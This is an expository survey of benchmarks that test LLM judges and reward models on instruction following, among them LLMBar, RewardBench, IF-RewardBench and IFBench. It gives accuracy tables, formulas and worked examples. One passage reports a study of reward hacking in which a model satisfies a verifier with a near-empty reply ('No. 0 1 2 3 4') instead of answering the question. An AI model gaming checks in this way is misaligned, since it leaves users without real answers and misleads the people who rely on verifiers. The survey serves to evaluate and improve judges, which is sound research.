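Two benchmarks are named IFBench. Peng and colleagues' IFBench tests evaluators, while Pyatkin and colleagues' tests models that write answers, so their scores measure different skills. Like IFEval, the second adds constraints to requests and checks the results with programs, but it covers a wider range of constraints.

Pyatkin and colleagues get their labels from verifiers, while Peng and colleagues got theirs from GPT-4o, which can also assess constraints on content and style. *RewardBench 2* tests evaluators in its Precise IF section using constraints from Pyatkin and colleagues' benchmark for models that write answers.

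Peng and colleagues also used programs as part of the evaluator. In their system, a language model finds the checkable constraints in an instruction and writes a Python script for each. If a script crashes, the model receives the error message and tries again. The system then adds the scripts' average result to an ordinary reward model's score. With GPT-4o mini writing the scripts, the full system chose correctly on 75.5% of the pairs in their IFBench, compared with 60.4% without this component.

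The benefit was clearest when the worse answer broke only one constraint. On those pairs, the system scored 78.0%, while its reward model alone scored 59.5%. On the 47 pairs with three or more broken constraints, the system scored 78.7%, while the best ordinary reward model in the comparison scored 87.2%. That group is small, but a good evaluator may not need to count anything to detect an answer that fails in several ways.

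### A constraint chosen to make the better-written answer fail

Usually, the constraint comes first and the models write answers to it. In an appendix to the LLMBar paper, Zeng and colleagues reversed this order so that the better-written answer would always fail the constraint. They called the resulting 89 pairs the CONSTRAINT subset.

They started with ordinary instructions that already had two answers, one from LLaMA-7B and a usually better-written one from the dataset. A program then searched for a constraint that the LLaMA-7B answer happened to meet and the dataset's answer did not. The search used nine fill-in-the-blank templates, and the table has an example of each.

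| Example of the constraint | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Exactly 23 words | 12 |
| Last word is "consequence" | 9 |
| Contains the word "order" | 7 |
| Does not contain the word "them" | 10 |
| 8th and 17th words are "eggs" and "pepper" | 9 |
| Exactly 5 sentences | 9 |
| Contains the letter x | 8 |
| Does not contain the letter f | 12 |
| Contains the letter b or does not contain the letter e | 13 |

Suppose LLaMA-7B describes an eye doctor's job in 23 plain words and the dataset has a polished description of 60 words. The program can put 23 into the first template, which makes the plain description the adherent answer. Neither description was written to be 23 words long, but a judge is given only the finished instruction and the two answers.

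Zeng and colleagues then added the constraint to the instruction. The new wording makes the constraint the first priority and explicitly allows a response to sacrifice accuracy, coherence or helpfulness to meet it. A judge therefore can't justify picking the better-written answer by arguing that a small violation matters less than quality. Finally, the researchers selected by hand the pairs in which the instruction and both answers made sense.

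GPT-4 scored 46.6% when its prompt included general rules about putting the instruction first. It chose the same answer in both orders on 76.4% of the 89 pairs. Together, these figures imply that it was right in both orders on 31 pairs, wrong in both on 37, and changed its choice on 21. It scored 55.6% with the best prompt, for which it first wrote criteria for a good answer and an answer of its own. With that prompt, it was right in both orders on 39 pairs and wrong in both on 29. Because there are so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the 55.6% score runs from about 47% to 65%, so GPT-4 may have done no better than guessing even with the best prompt.

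Asking GPT-4 to reconsider when its two verdicts conflicted made it far more consistent (96.6% agreement) but left its accuracy at 47.8%. Weaker models chose the polished but wrong answer more reliably. PaLM 2, with the rules in its prompt, scored 19.1% and chose the wrong answer in both orders on 62 of the 89 pairs.

These results are for models from 2023. The closest recent figures come from Precise IF and Peng and colleagues' IFBench, where Gemini 3 Flash reaches about 80%. Current judges are clearly better at noticing whether an answer meets a constraint. But the wrong answers in those sets weren't designed to be more attractive than the correct ones, so the scores are weak evidence of how the same judges would handle the CONSTRAINT pairs. A tester could easily rerun the CONSTRAINT subset, since a program can recheck every label.

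### Constraints that a program cannot check

Zhou and colleagues left out instructions such as "write with a funny tone" because people disagree about what would satisfy them. Some constraints that look countable are also hard to check. Wen and colleagues give the example of asking for ten titles of no more than eight words each. A program can easily count the words, but it must first find where each title starts and ends, and a model may number the titles, put them in a table or add a comment after each. An instruction to put every adjective that expresses a feeling in bold is even harder to check, because the program must identify those adjectives.

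Language is another restriction. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) notes that most benchmarks of this kind focus on English. The word counter in the example about the sky would fail on Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words. Some later benchmarks add rules for French, Japanese and Spanish, while one for Chinese relies mainly on a language model with a checklist.

Program-checked tests therefore concentrate on certain constraints, and these are the ones that judges handle best. Wen and colleagues sorted the constraints in IF-RewardBench into seven categories and measured how well judges verified each one. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares a judge's yes-or-no answers with the correct ones:

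$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TP$ and $TN$ are the numbers of met and broken constraints, respectively, that the judge marks correctly. $FP$ is the number of broken constraints it marks as met, and $FN$ is the number of met constraints it marks as broken. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose answers are unrelated to the truth scores about 0.

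Like the kappa figures for the annotators, this measure accounts for the high share of constraints that the responses meet. If 75 of 100 constraints are met, a judge that answers "yes" every time is 75% accurate, but its coefficient is 0 by convention. A judge that recognizes 70 of the 75 met constraints and catches 15 of the 25 violations is 85% accurate and has a coefficient of 0.58.

By this measure, judges generally did better on numerical and format constraints, such as a 15-line poem or output in JSON. They did worse on style, such as writing magical realism, and on situation, such as answering as Churchill near the end of the Second World War. Style and situation also had the widest gaps between judges and people. Wen and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no verdict may not suit such constraints, because an answer can capture a character to varying degrees. Judges also had more trouble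 when an instruction set out a sequence of tasks or made a requirement conditional.

A judge's score on verifier-labeled pairs may therefore overstate how well it would do on requests about tone or character. Developers also need a judge most for these requests, since no script can check whether a response follows them.

### What a passing answer can leave out

In pairs labeled by a verifier, the answer that fails the constraint looks better only by accident, as when an answer over a word limit seems more thorough. To test whether polish misleads an evaluator, a tester has to select such pairs, for example by showing people both answers without telling them the constraint and keeping only the pairs in which they prefer the one that fails.

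Conversely, a program can pass an answer that hardly addresses the request. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found such answers from current models on Pyatkin and colleagues' IFBench. Asked to answer a question and include exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passes the verifier. Without the number constraint, it gave a substantial explanation.

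Yoon and colleagues had three strong language models rate, from 1 to 10, how well each reply answered the request. The explanation averaged 9.33 and the five-number reply 2.00. Across the models they tested, quality was high on the plain requests and fell when they added constraints, and the models that satisfied the most constraints tended to have the lowest quality. The size of the drop is uncertain because the judges may favor fuller answers, but the five-number reply clearly doesn't explain anything. Yoon and colleagues also found that using the verifier as a training reward can encourage such replies.

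The same weakness can produce the kind of wrong label that Land and Bikel traced to automatic rules. If a tester paired the five-number reply with a full explanation that contained six numbers, the verifier would label the reply as better, and a judge that chose the explanation would lose a point. Frick and colleagues assume that expert humans would always prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one. That is reasonable for a mathematics problem, where the user wants the correct answer, but less so for a rule about commas or the number of digits. The hand-checking in *RewardBench 2* guards against such labels but gives up some of the speed that makes verifiers attractive.

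## How often do judges and reward models pick the wrong answer?

In 2023, GPT-4 with a plain prompt chose the wrong answer in about 27% of LLMBar's adversarial pairs. ChatGPT, Llama 2 and three reward models were wrong in more than 60%. In results from 2026, the best evaluators were wrong on about 11% of the same pairs. They still make many mistakes on a test that has them rank several answers to a demanding instruction, even though the worse answers in it have little extra polish.

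### Plain prompts in 2023

In the plain prompt, Zeng and colleagues asked the judge to pick the better answer for the instruction and reply only with its choice. The prompt didn't define "better" or rank following the instruction above detail and tone. The table gives accuracy in percent, and random guessing would score 50% in every column.

| Evaluator | Natural | NEIGHBOR | GPTINST | GPTOUT | MANUAL | Adversarial average |
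|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.5 | 64.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 | 73.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 82.0 | 51.1 | 66.8 | 62.8 | 62.0 | 60.7 |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | 76.0 | 44.4 | 45.1 | 56.4 | 44.6 | 47.6 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 77.0 | 19.0 | 25.5 | 55.3 | 30.4 | 32.6 |
| ChatGPT | 79.0 | 17.9 | 29.3 | 43.6 | 37.0 | 32.0 |
| AlpacaFarm reward model, human labels | 70.0 | 38.1 | 30.4 | 51.1 | 32.6 | 38.0 |
| AlpacaFarm reward model, model labels | 68.0 | 17.9 | 20.7 | 59.6 | 26.1 | 31.1 |
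| SteamSHP | 63.5 | 23.1 | 26.1 | 37.2 | 38.0 | 31.1 |

ChatGPT's adversarial scores are low partly because Zeng and colleagues used it in the filter that selected the pairs. The average gives each subset equal weight, although NEIGHBOR has nearly three times as many pairs as MANUAL. If every pair counted equally, GPT-4 would score about 71% and ChatGPT about 28%.

GPT-4's mistakes on the adversarial pairs were mostly consistent across the two answer orders. On NEIGHBOR, its accuracy and positional agreement imply that it chose the right answer in both orders on 79 of the 134 pairs, the wrong answer in both on 41 (nearly a third), and different answers on 14. On the 100 natural pairs, it chose the wrong answer in both orders on only five.

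Seven of the eight evaluators did worst on NEIGHBOR, where the answer that ignored the instruction usually came from a stronger writer than the answer that followed it. On GPTOUT, where GPT-4 wrote a deliberately unhelpful answer, several of the weaker evaluators scored close to chance. These results suggest that good writing misled the evaluators. However, GPTOUT has only 47 pairs, so its scores are uncertain by about 14 points either way.

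Asking GPT-4 to score each answer separately made little difference: its accuracy on the adversarial pairs was 74.0%, compared with 73.1% when it saw both answers together. Zeng and colleagues also tested Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter model trained specifically to grade answers. Its accuracy was only 47.7%, even with a scoring guide about following the instruction, so training a model to grade didn't by itself make it reliable on these pairs.

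On three older tests, FairEval, LLMEval² and MT-Bench, Zeng and colleagues found only small differences between the same strong and weak judges. A developer choosing a judge from those results could reasonably have picked ChatGPT, which cost about a thirtieth as much as GPT-4, without knowing how differently the two judged polished answers that ignored the instruction.

### Reward models after LLMBar

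One of the two AlpacaFarm reward models was trained on human preferences and the other on preferences from language models. The model trained on human preferences did better on NEIGHBOR, at 38.1% against 17.9%, but both were well below chance. SteamSHP, which reads two answers together and chooses one, did no better on average. It picked the same answer in both orders on 88.8% of adversarial pairs, so its low score also came from a consistent preference.

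In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) included LLMBar in a larger test called RewardBench, the predecessor of *RewardBench 2*, and evaluated more than 80 models. The test's Chat category has 358 pairs. Many of them compare a strong model's answer with a weak one's, such as GPT-4 Turbo's with Alpaca 7B's. The Chat Hard category has 456 pairs, made up of all 419 LLMBar pairs and 37 MT-Bench pairs whose answers had similar ratings.

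| Evaluator | Chat | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 96.9% | 76.8% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 99.4% | 65.1% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 96.9% | 57.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (prompted) | 93.4% | 56.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (prompted) | 92.2% | 44.5% |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa reward model | 83.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | 35.5% | 62.9% |

Most of these evaluators did very well on Chat, where the stronger model's answer is likely to be both better and better written. FsfairX made almost no mistakes there but was wrong on about a third of the Chat Hard pairs. The OpenAssistant reward model scored well above chance on Chat but well below it on Chat Hard. Chat Hard also includes LLMBar's 100 natural pairs, so an evaluator can do even worse on the adversarial pairs than its overall score suggests. Starling-RM-34B scored 91.0% on the natural pairs but 31.3% on the adversarial NEIGHBOR pairs.

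Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a very small model, had the opposite pattern. It wasn't a conventional reward model, because its developers had used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy directly on chosen and rejected answers. Lambert and colleagues obtained a reward from such a model by measuring how much training had changed the probability of each answer:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

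Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the trained model gives to answer $y$ for instruction $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before this training. The constant $\beta$ sets the scale. The term with $Z(x)$ depends only on the instruction, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same instruction. If training doubled the probability of one answer and left the other's unchanged, the first would score higher.

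With this score, the small Qwen model did better than chance on Chat Hard but much worse than chance on Chat. The score may have favored plainer or shorter answers, which would help on LLMBar and hurt on Chat. A tester who ran only the adversarial pairs could mistake that bias for an ability to follow instructions. ArmoRM's scores are more convincing because it did well on both categories.

ArmoRM averaged 70.2% over the four adversarial subsets, close to what GPT-4 had scored with a plain prompt the year before. Lambert and colleagues suggest that reward models struggle with these pairs because the two answers can have a similar style but slightly different subjects. That would explain scores near 50%, but not scores far below it.

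Reward models have improved a lot since then. Wen and colleagues found that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B got 88.1% of LLMBar's adversarial pairs right. The model is about the same size as ArmoRM and also builds on a Llama 3 model, so the gain probably came from better training rather than scale. However, LLMBar has been public since 2023 and was part of a popular leaderboard, so some of the improvement could come from developers selecting data or models that did well on it.

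The improvement is also uneven. In the same tests, InternLM2-20B-Reward scored only 71.8% on LLMBar, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model from the *RewardBench 2* team scored 81.5%.

### LLMBar in 2026

Among general models that Wen and colleagues prompted as judges, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest adversarial score, at 88.7%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 88.1%, GLM-4.6 86.8% and GPT-5 mini 85.3%. These four and the Skywork reward model are within 3.4 points of each other. With 319 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 88.1% runs from about 84% to 91%, so the test is close to saturation, as Wen and colleagues point out.

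Zeng and colleagues' two experts agreed on 95% of the adversarial pairs they both judged, so accuracy may still rise by a few percentage points. Some of the remaining mistakes may also come from debatable labels, such as the one for the pair about inventing a nickname.

The rise from GPT-4's 73.1% to Gemini 3 Flash's 88.7% overstates how much the models improved, because Wen and colleagues' prompt, unlike the 2023 prompt, stressed following the instruction. Adding rules that stressed this raised GPT-4's score to 80.8% in 2023, so the prompt could account for about half of the gain.

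Many other judges still score far below 100%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 43.9% in Wen and colleagues' tests, and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct scored 61.1%. In *VERA*, Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models on nearly 100,000 judged pairs and tested them on LLMBar's adversarial subsets. The 8-billion-parameter judge scored 56.1% and the 14-billion-parameter judge scored 55.0%. After further training on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, they scored 59.6% and 57.1%.

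Xu and colleagues improved these scores by estimating when a judge was likely to be wrong. They recorded its hidden activations, the internal numbers that it computes just before giving a verdict. For each possible verdict $c$, they averaged the activations for correct judgments and subtracted the average for incorrect ones:

$$v_c = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \hat y = c,\ \text{correct}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \hat y = c,\ \text{incorrect}]$$

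Here $h$ is the activation and $\hat y$ is the judge's verdict. A new judgment counts as more reliable if its activation points close to $v_c$ for the verdict the judge gave. Comparing judgments with the same verdict keeps the measure from detecting only whether the judge picked the first or second answer.

During training on the Chatbot Arena votes, Xu and colleagues put more weight on correcting wrong verdicts that scored as unreliable on this measure. They also kept examples for later rounds if the estimate disagreed with the actual result. The method raised the 8-billion-parameter judge to 65.0% on LLMBar and the 14-billion-parameter judge to 70.2%. These scores are still well below those of the best evaluators, although the judges weren't trained on LLMBar.

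By contrast, Wen and colleagues got 78.7% from the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without fine-tuning it. Their prompt stressed the instruction, and they let the model think before answering, while Xu and colleagues read the verdict directly from the probabilities of the possible choices. The studies differ in too many ways to show which change mattered, but a model may not keep its score after fine-tuning or with a different prompt.

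### Ranking several answers

On IF-RewardBench, Wen and colleagues asked evaluators to rank up to eight answers to the same instruction. They measured success with Kendall's correlation, which compares two rankings one pair at a time:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_g)(C+D+T_j)}}$$

$C$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $T_g$ counts pairs tied only in the correct ranking, and $T_j$ counts pairs tied only in the judge's ranking.

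Suppose the correct order of four answers is A, B, C, D, which gives six pairs. A judge that ranks them B, A, C, D gets five pairs right and one wrong, so its correlation is $(5-1)/6 = 0.67$. A judge that puts A first and B second but ties C and D gets five pairs right and none wrong, so its correlation is $5/\sqrt{5 \times 6} = 0.91$. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and random rankings average 0.

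Wen and colleagues ran the test with and without a checklist. With the checklist, they ranked the answers by the share of constraints the judge marked as met. Without it, a general model compared every pair of answers, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Reward models scored the answers directly.

| Evaluator | With a checklist | Without a checklist |
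|---|---|---|
| People | 0.755 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.609 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.525 | not tested |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.238 | 0.054 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | not applicable | 0.133 |

If there are no ties, a judge with a correlation of $\tau$ orders a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of the pairs correctly. By that rough conversion, people get about 88% of pairs right, Gemini 3 Pro about 80%, and the Skywork reward model about 57%. Skywork had the highest correlation of the eight dedicated reward models, all of which were below 0.2.

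The models in the table are no longer the newest. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger ones, which may score higher.

Judges were much better at recognizing met constraints than at catching violations. Wen and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For violations, precision is the share of reported violations that are real, and recall is the share of real violations that the judge reports. With precision $P$ and recall $R$,

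$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.91 at identifying met constraints and 0.68 at identifying violations, compared with 0.92 and 0.74 for people. Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct scored 0.84 on met constraints but 0.25 on violations. A judge that marks nearly everything as met will give many answers the same score and have trouble ranking them.

Every general model that Wen and colleagues tested with and without a checklist did better with one. People had corrected the checklists, so a judge that had to write its own might benefit less. Judges also graded answers individually with a checklist but compared them in pairs without one, so the checklist may not explain all of the improvement.

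### Why high and low scores can both be right

The Skywork reward model gets 88.1% of LLMBar's adversarial pairs right but is only slightly better than chance on IF-RewardBench. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct has a similar gap. It scores 83.1% on LLMBar, but its correlation on IF-RewardBench is 0.054 without a checklist.

These results are compatible because the tests require different skills. On many LLMBar pairs, the worse answer responds to a different question, such as by giving the formula for a cube's surface area instead of the number. An evaluator that notices this can reject the answer without checking any details. On IF-RewardBench, each instruction has several constraints, and two on-topic, equally readable answers may differ in whether they meet just one of them. Wen and colleagues also found that judges did worse as the number of constraints rose and when stronger models had written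 the answers, probably because those answers differed less in quality.

Low scores on IF-RewardBench also don't measure how strongly polish attracts a judge, because the annotators removed pairs with a clear lure. Most judges scored somewhat above chance on IF-RewardBench, while LLMBar's weakest evaluators scored far below it. We would expect scores somewhat above chance from judges that often fail to notice a violation, although a small preference for style could still have some effect.

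Most judges do much worse than random on one group of instructions in IF-RewardBench, in which the system prompt, where a developer sets rules for the conversation, conflicts with the user's message. For example, one system prompt requires a reply of exactly one sentence in double quotation marks. The user then asks why Algiers is the best place for a vacation and requests at least two sentences in single quotation marks. The benchmark labels the one-sentence answer as better because the system prompt takes priority.

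Gemini 3 Flash chose the shorter answer, but GPT-5 mini and GLM-4.6 chose the longer one. GLM-4.6's stated reason was that the user's latest and more specific request should take priority. GPT-5 mini also cited the longer answer's more substantive reasons, so detail may have helped that answer win. On instructions from the same source as these conflicts, 14 of 16 evaluators had negative correlations. GLM-4.6 had the lowest, at −0.568, which means it got only about one pair in five right.

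The judges in this case noticed the difference between the answers but ranked their criteria in the wrong order. A similar problem can arise when the answers are equally polished. When Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on two-digit addition in base 9, it scored 21.3%, compared with 63.9% in base 10. It may have been marking sums as correct if they were right in base 10. A tester has to look at the pairs to find out what causes a score far below chance.

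### Choosing the best of eight answers

Lambert and colleagues said they still needed to find out whether reward models that score high on RewardBench are also useful in training. Wen and colleagues tested a related use, in which a judge selects the best of several answers.

The researchers took 300 new instructions from an online chat platform and had one of sixteen models write eight answers to each. As with IF-RewardBench, people marked which constraints each answer met. Fifteen evaluators then each picked an answer for every instruction, and the researchers calculated the average share of constraints that the chosen answers met. If an evaluator tied several answers for first place, the researchers used the average share for those answers.

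Without checklists, the answers that GPT-5 mini chose met 85.7% of their constraints, and those that Gemini 3 Flash chose met 85.4%. At the low end, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's choices met 79.6%. That model had a correlation of zero on IF-RewardBench without a checklist, so its result may be close to that of random selection. If so, the best judge raised the share of constraints met by about six percentage points over random selection.

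To find out which benchmark best predicted these results, Wen and colleagues used Somers' D. It compares two rankings of the same judges:

$$D = \frac{N_{\text{same}} - N_{\text{opposite}}}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of pairs of judges, which is 105 for 15 judges. $N_{\text{same}}$ counts the pairs in which the judge with the higher benchmark score also did better at choosing from eight answers, and $N_{\text{opposite}}$ counts the pairs in which that judge did worse. The value is 1 if the benchmark predicts the better judge every time and about 0 if it predicts no better than chance.

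Wen and colleagues report that IF-RewardBench was significantly more strongly related to the results than the older tests were. The values below are calculated from their published scores without checklists. Ties on a benchmark count as neither the same nor opposite.

| Benchmark | Judge pairs in the same order | Judge pairs in the opposite order | Somers' D |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF-RewardBench | 96 | 9 | 0.83 |
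| LLMBar adversarial | 85 | 19 | 0.63 |
| Precise IF (*RewardBench 2*) | 84 | 20 | 0.61 |
| Peng and colleagues' IFBench | 83 | 22 | 0.58 |

All four benchmarks were useful predictors, so judges with higher LLMBar scores were usually better at choosing from eight answers too. The Skywork reward model was an exception. It tied for second place on LLMBar but came eighth at choosing, and the answers it chose met 81.7% of their constraints. It ranked seventh on IF-RewardBench without a checklist, which was much closer to its eighth place at choosing.

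This comparison favored IF-RewardBench because the new task closely resembled it. The comparison also included only 15 evaluators, and many of their results differed by less than a percentage point, so a few changes in their ranking could alter the correlations.

LLMBar is closer to a developer's task of comparing answers from several models or choosing which model to release. Choosing among eight answers from one model shows little about how a judge would handle either task. A fairer test of LLMBar would use answers from models that differ in writing ability and measure how often each judge picks one that meets the user's constraints.

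## Do evaluators miss the violation or discount it?

An evaluator may choose a polished answer that breaks the instruction because it misses the violation, which leaves polish as the main difference between the answers. Or it may notice the violation but give polish more weight. LLMBar records only which answer an evaluator picked, so its scores can't distinguish the two cases. Developers need to know which is happening, since helping an evaluator find violations does little if it already finds them.

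A judge notices a violation, in the sense used here, if it correctly answers a direct question about the constraint for each answer. Let $d$ be the share of pairs on which it notices, $p_1$ its accuracy on those pairs, and $p_2$ its accuracy on the pairs where it misses the violation. Then

$$P(\text{correct}) = d\,p_1 + (1-d)\,p_2$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $d = 0.6$, $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.2$. The judge's accuracy is then $0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62$. Out of every 100 pairs, it gets 38 wrong, 32 after missing the violation and 6 after noticing it. Here $p_2$ is below 0.5 because a judge that misses the violation will tend to choose the polished answer. On pairs without a lure, $p_2$ would be close to 0.5.

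Another invented judge can reach the same accuracy in a very different way.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the violation | 60% | 95% |
| Correct after noticing | 90% | 64% |
| Correct after missing | 20% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 62% | 62% |
| Accuracy if it noticed every violation | 90% | 64% |
| Accuracy if it always chose correctly after noticing | 68% | 96% |

A judge that misses violations needs help checking constraints, while one that detects violations but discounts them needs a different order of priorities. Even a score far below chance doesn't show which problem a judge has. A judge that misses every violation and picks the polished answer 80% of the time scores 20%, and so does a judge that detects every violation but discounts it 80% of the time.

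### How polish outweighs a violation in a reward model

A reward model outputs only a number, so a tester can't ask it about a constraint. The distinction still applies to how it arrives at the number. Imagine a reward model whose score depends on two features: $a$, which is 1 if the answer follows the instruction and 0 if it doesn't, and $s$, the answer's polish on a scale from 0 to 10. With weights $w_a$ and $w_s$, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

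$$P(R_1 \succ R_2 \mid Q) = \sigma\big(w_a(a_1 - a_2) + w_s(s_1 - s_2)\big)$$

Let $w_a = 2$ and $w_s = 0.5$, and suppose the adherent answer has a polish of 2 and the off-instruction answer has a polish of 8. Following the instruction adds 2 points to the adherent answer's relative score, but the gap in polish subtracts 3, so its chance of being preferred is $\sigma(-1)$, or 27%. This reward model detects the violation but discounts it, because the gap in polish outweighs it. The two features cancel when the gap is 4.

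If $w_a$ were 0, the reward model would miss the violation, and the adherent answer's chance would fall to $\sigma(-3)$, about 5%. Both versions give the off-instruction answer the higher score, so they make the same mistake on this pair. But when the answers are equally polished, the version with $w_a = 2$ gives the adherent answer an 88% chance, while the version with $w_a = 0$ gives it 50%.

Ordinary preference data may not determine which weights a reward model learns. Suppose that in every training pair the preferred answer follows the instruction, the other doesn't, and the preferred answer is also 4 points more polished. The difference in scores is then $w_a + 4w_s$, and any weights that give the same difference fit the data equally well. The last column shows the result for the pair above, in which the off-instruction answer is 6 points more polished.

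| $w_a$ | $w_s$ | Chance for the preferred answer in training | Chance for the adherent answer against the lure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 98% | 27% |
| 0 | 1 | 98% | 0.2% |

More training pairs of the same kind would not help the developer choose among these rows. The developer needs pairs in which the plainer answer follows the instruction and the labels prefer it. Real data contains some of these pairs, but if there are only a few, the weights remain uncertain. In ordinary linear regression with two features, a correlation of 0.9 between them makes the variance of each estimated weight more than five times what it would be if they were uncorrelated.

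Real reward models also have to learn their features from the data. If nothing in training depends on whether an answer has exactly 23 words, the model may never learn to represent the word count. It will then miss such violations even if it strongly favors answers that follow instructions in general.

### Instructions that ask for an unhelpful answer

One way to isolate discounting is to make the requirement hard to overlook. The NEGATION subset, which Zeng and colleagues built alongside the CONSTRAINT pairs, comes close to doing this. Starting from an instruction and a helpful answer, they had GPT-4 write an unhelpful answer that resembled a correct one. They then added a prefix to the instruction that openly asked for an unhelpful response, so the unhelpful answer was the one that followed the instruction. They ran the ChatGPT filter and then checked the remaining pairs by hand.

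A companion set called NORMAL has the same answers but keeps the original instruction, so the helpful answer is the correct choice. The published percentages fit a set of 59 pairs. The prompts for all the judges below included the general rules about prioritizing the instruction.

| Judge | Accuracy on NORMAL | Accuracy on NEGATION |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| ChatGPT, March 2023 version | 99.2% | 84.7% |
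| PaLM 2 | 98.3% | 80.5% |
| ChatGPT, June 2023 version | 99.2% | 20.3% |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | 97.5% | 9.3% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 99.2% | 5.9% |

Llama 2's verdicts barely changed when an added prefix made the instruction ask for the opposite. It chose the helpful answer 99% of the time under the original instruction and 94% of the time with the prefix. It chose the helpful answer in both orders on 52 of the 59 NEGATION pairs, and it did not choose the unhelpful answer in both orders on any pair. GPT-4 almost completely reversed its choices, picking the unhelpful answer in both orders on 56 pairs.

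Zeng and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that weaker judges often fail to consider the prefix at all. Llama 2 could also have read the prefix, which was plainly visible, and discounted it. The NORMAL scores show only that Llama 2 could tell the helpful answer from the unhelpful one. A judge that overlooked the prefix would produce the same table as one that always favored helpfulness.

For at least two other models, the judges' written explanations suggest that they missed the violation rather than discounted it. When the prompt asked for an explanation before the verdict, PaLM 2's score fell from 80.5% to 51.7%, and that of the March version of ChatGPT fell from 84.7% to 29.7%. Zeng and colleagues found that these explanations often left out the prefix and gave sound reasons for preferring the helpful answer. A judge that discounted the prefix would more likely have mentioned it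 and then set it aside. However, both models had usually followed the prefix when they gave only a verdict, so the same judge can take account of a requirement under one prompt and miss it under another.

The June version of ChatGPT's score rose from 20.3% to 69.5% when it first wrote criteria for a good answer and its own answer. The prompt already told it to put the instruction first, so the added steps mainly made it work out what the instruction required. This suggests that it had been missing the violation rather than discounting it, although having its own unhelpful answer for comparison could also have helped. The same steps raised Llama 2's score only to 16.1%.

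ChatGPT's scores on NEGATION are hard to interpret because of the filter, and GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it wrote the unhelpful answers. Those answers were also designed to look correct, so GPT-4 had to set aside helpfulness to choose them, but not necessarily polish.

Even so, GPT-4's 97.5% helps to explain its 46.6% on the CONSTRAINT pairs with the same rules. In both sets, the judge has to put an unusual demand ahead of ordinary quality. GPT-4 almost always did so when the demand was for unhelpfulness, so it probably didn't fail on word counts and forbidden letters because it was unwilling to choose a worse-seeming answer. It more likely failed to work out which answer met the constraint.

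The formula puts a rough upper limit on how often GPT-4 noticed the violation in the CONSTRAINT pairs. Suppose its accuracy after noticing one, $p_1$, was 97.5%, as in the other set. Its overall score was 46.6%, so it noticed at most 48% of the violations, which assumes it was wrong every time it missed one. If it was right 20% of the time after a miss, it noticed about 34%. These estimates assume $p_1$ is the same in both sets, but the strong polish in the CONSTRAINT pairs could have lowered it.

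*Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests whether models that write answers can follow instructions that go against habits from fine-tuning, such as requests for code without comments, text with deliberate flaws or wrong answers. Models often struggle to do so. A judge with similar training may also default to ordinary helpfulness, which would fit Llama 2's score on NEGATION. The benchmark doesn't distinguish overlooking an odd request from overriding it, so it is stronger evidence that the habit exists than for either explanation.

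### What predicts a judge's choice

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) draw nearly the same distinction in *JudgeProfile*, on a much larger scale. They separate perception (how a judge compares two answers on each quality) from prioritization (how much each quality counts in its overall choice). They gave 21 judges 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public sources. For each pair, every judge chose an overall winner and separately compared the answers on 87 attributes, including instruction adherence, constraint satisfaction, verbosity and formatting.

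For each attribute, the evaluator says which answer has more of the named quality, not whether either answer meets a particular requirement. Both answers may break a word limit, for example, but by different amounts. Choosing one as "more adherent" is therefore weaker evidence that the evaluator noticed a violation than correctly judging whether an answer meets a named constraint.

When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons that Cao and colleagues counted. Agreement was higher for visible features (96.2% for verbosity and 94.4% for organization) but only 76.1% for instruction adherence. Some of the conflicting choices could therefore arise because one judge noticed a violation that the other missed. The preference could also shape the adherence judgment, if a judge that likes an answer for its polish is more inclined to say it follows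 the instruction.

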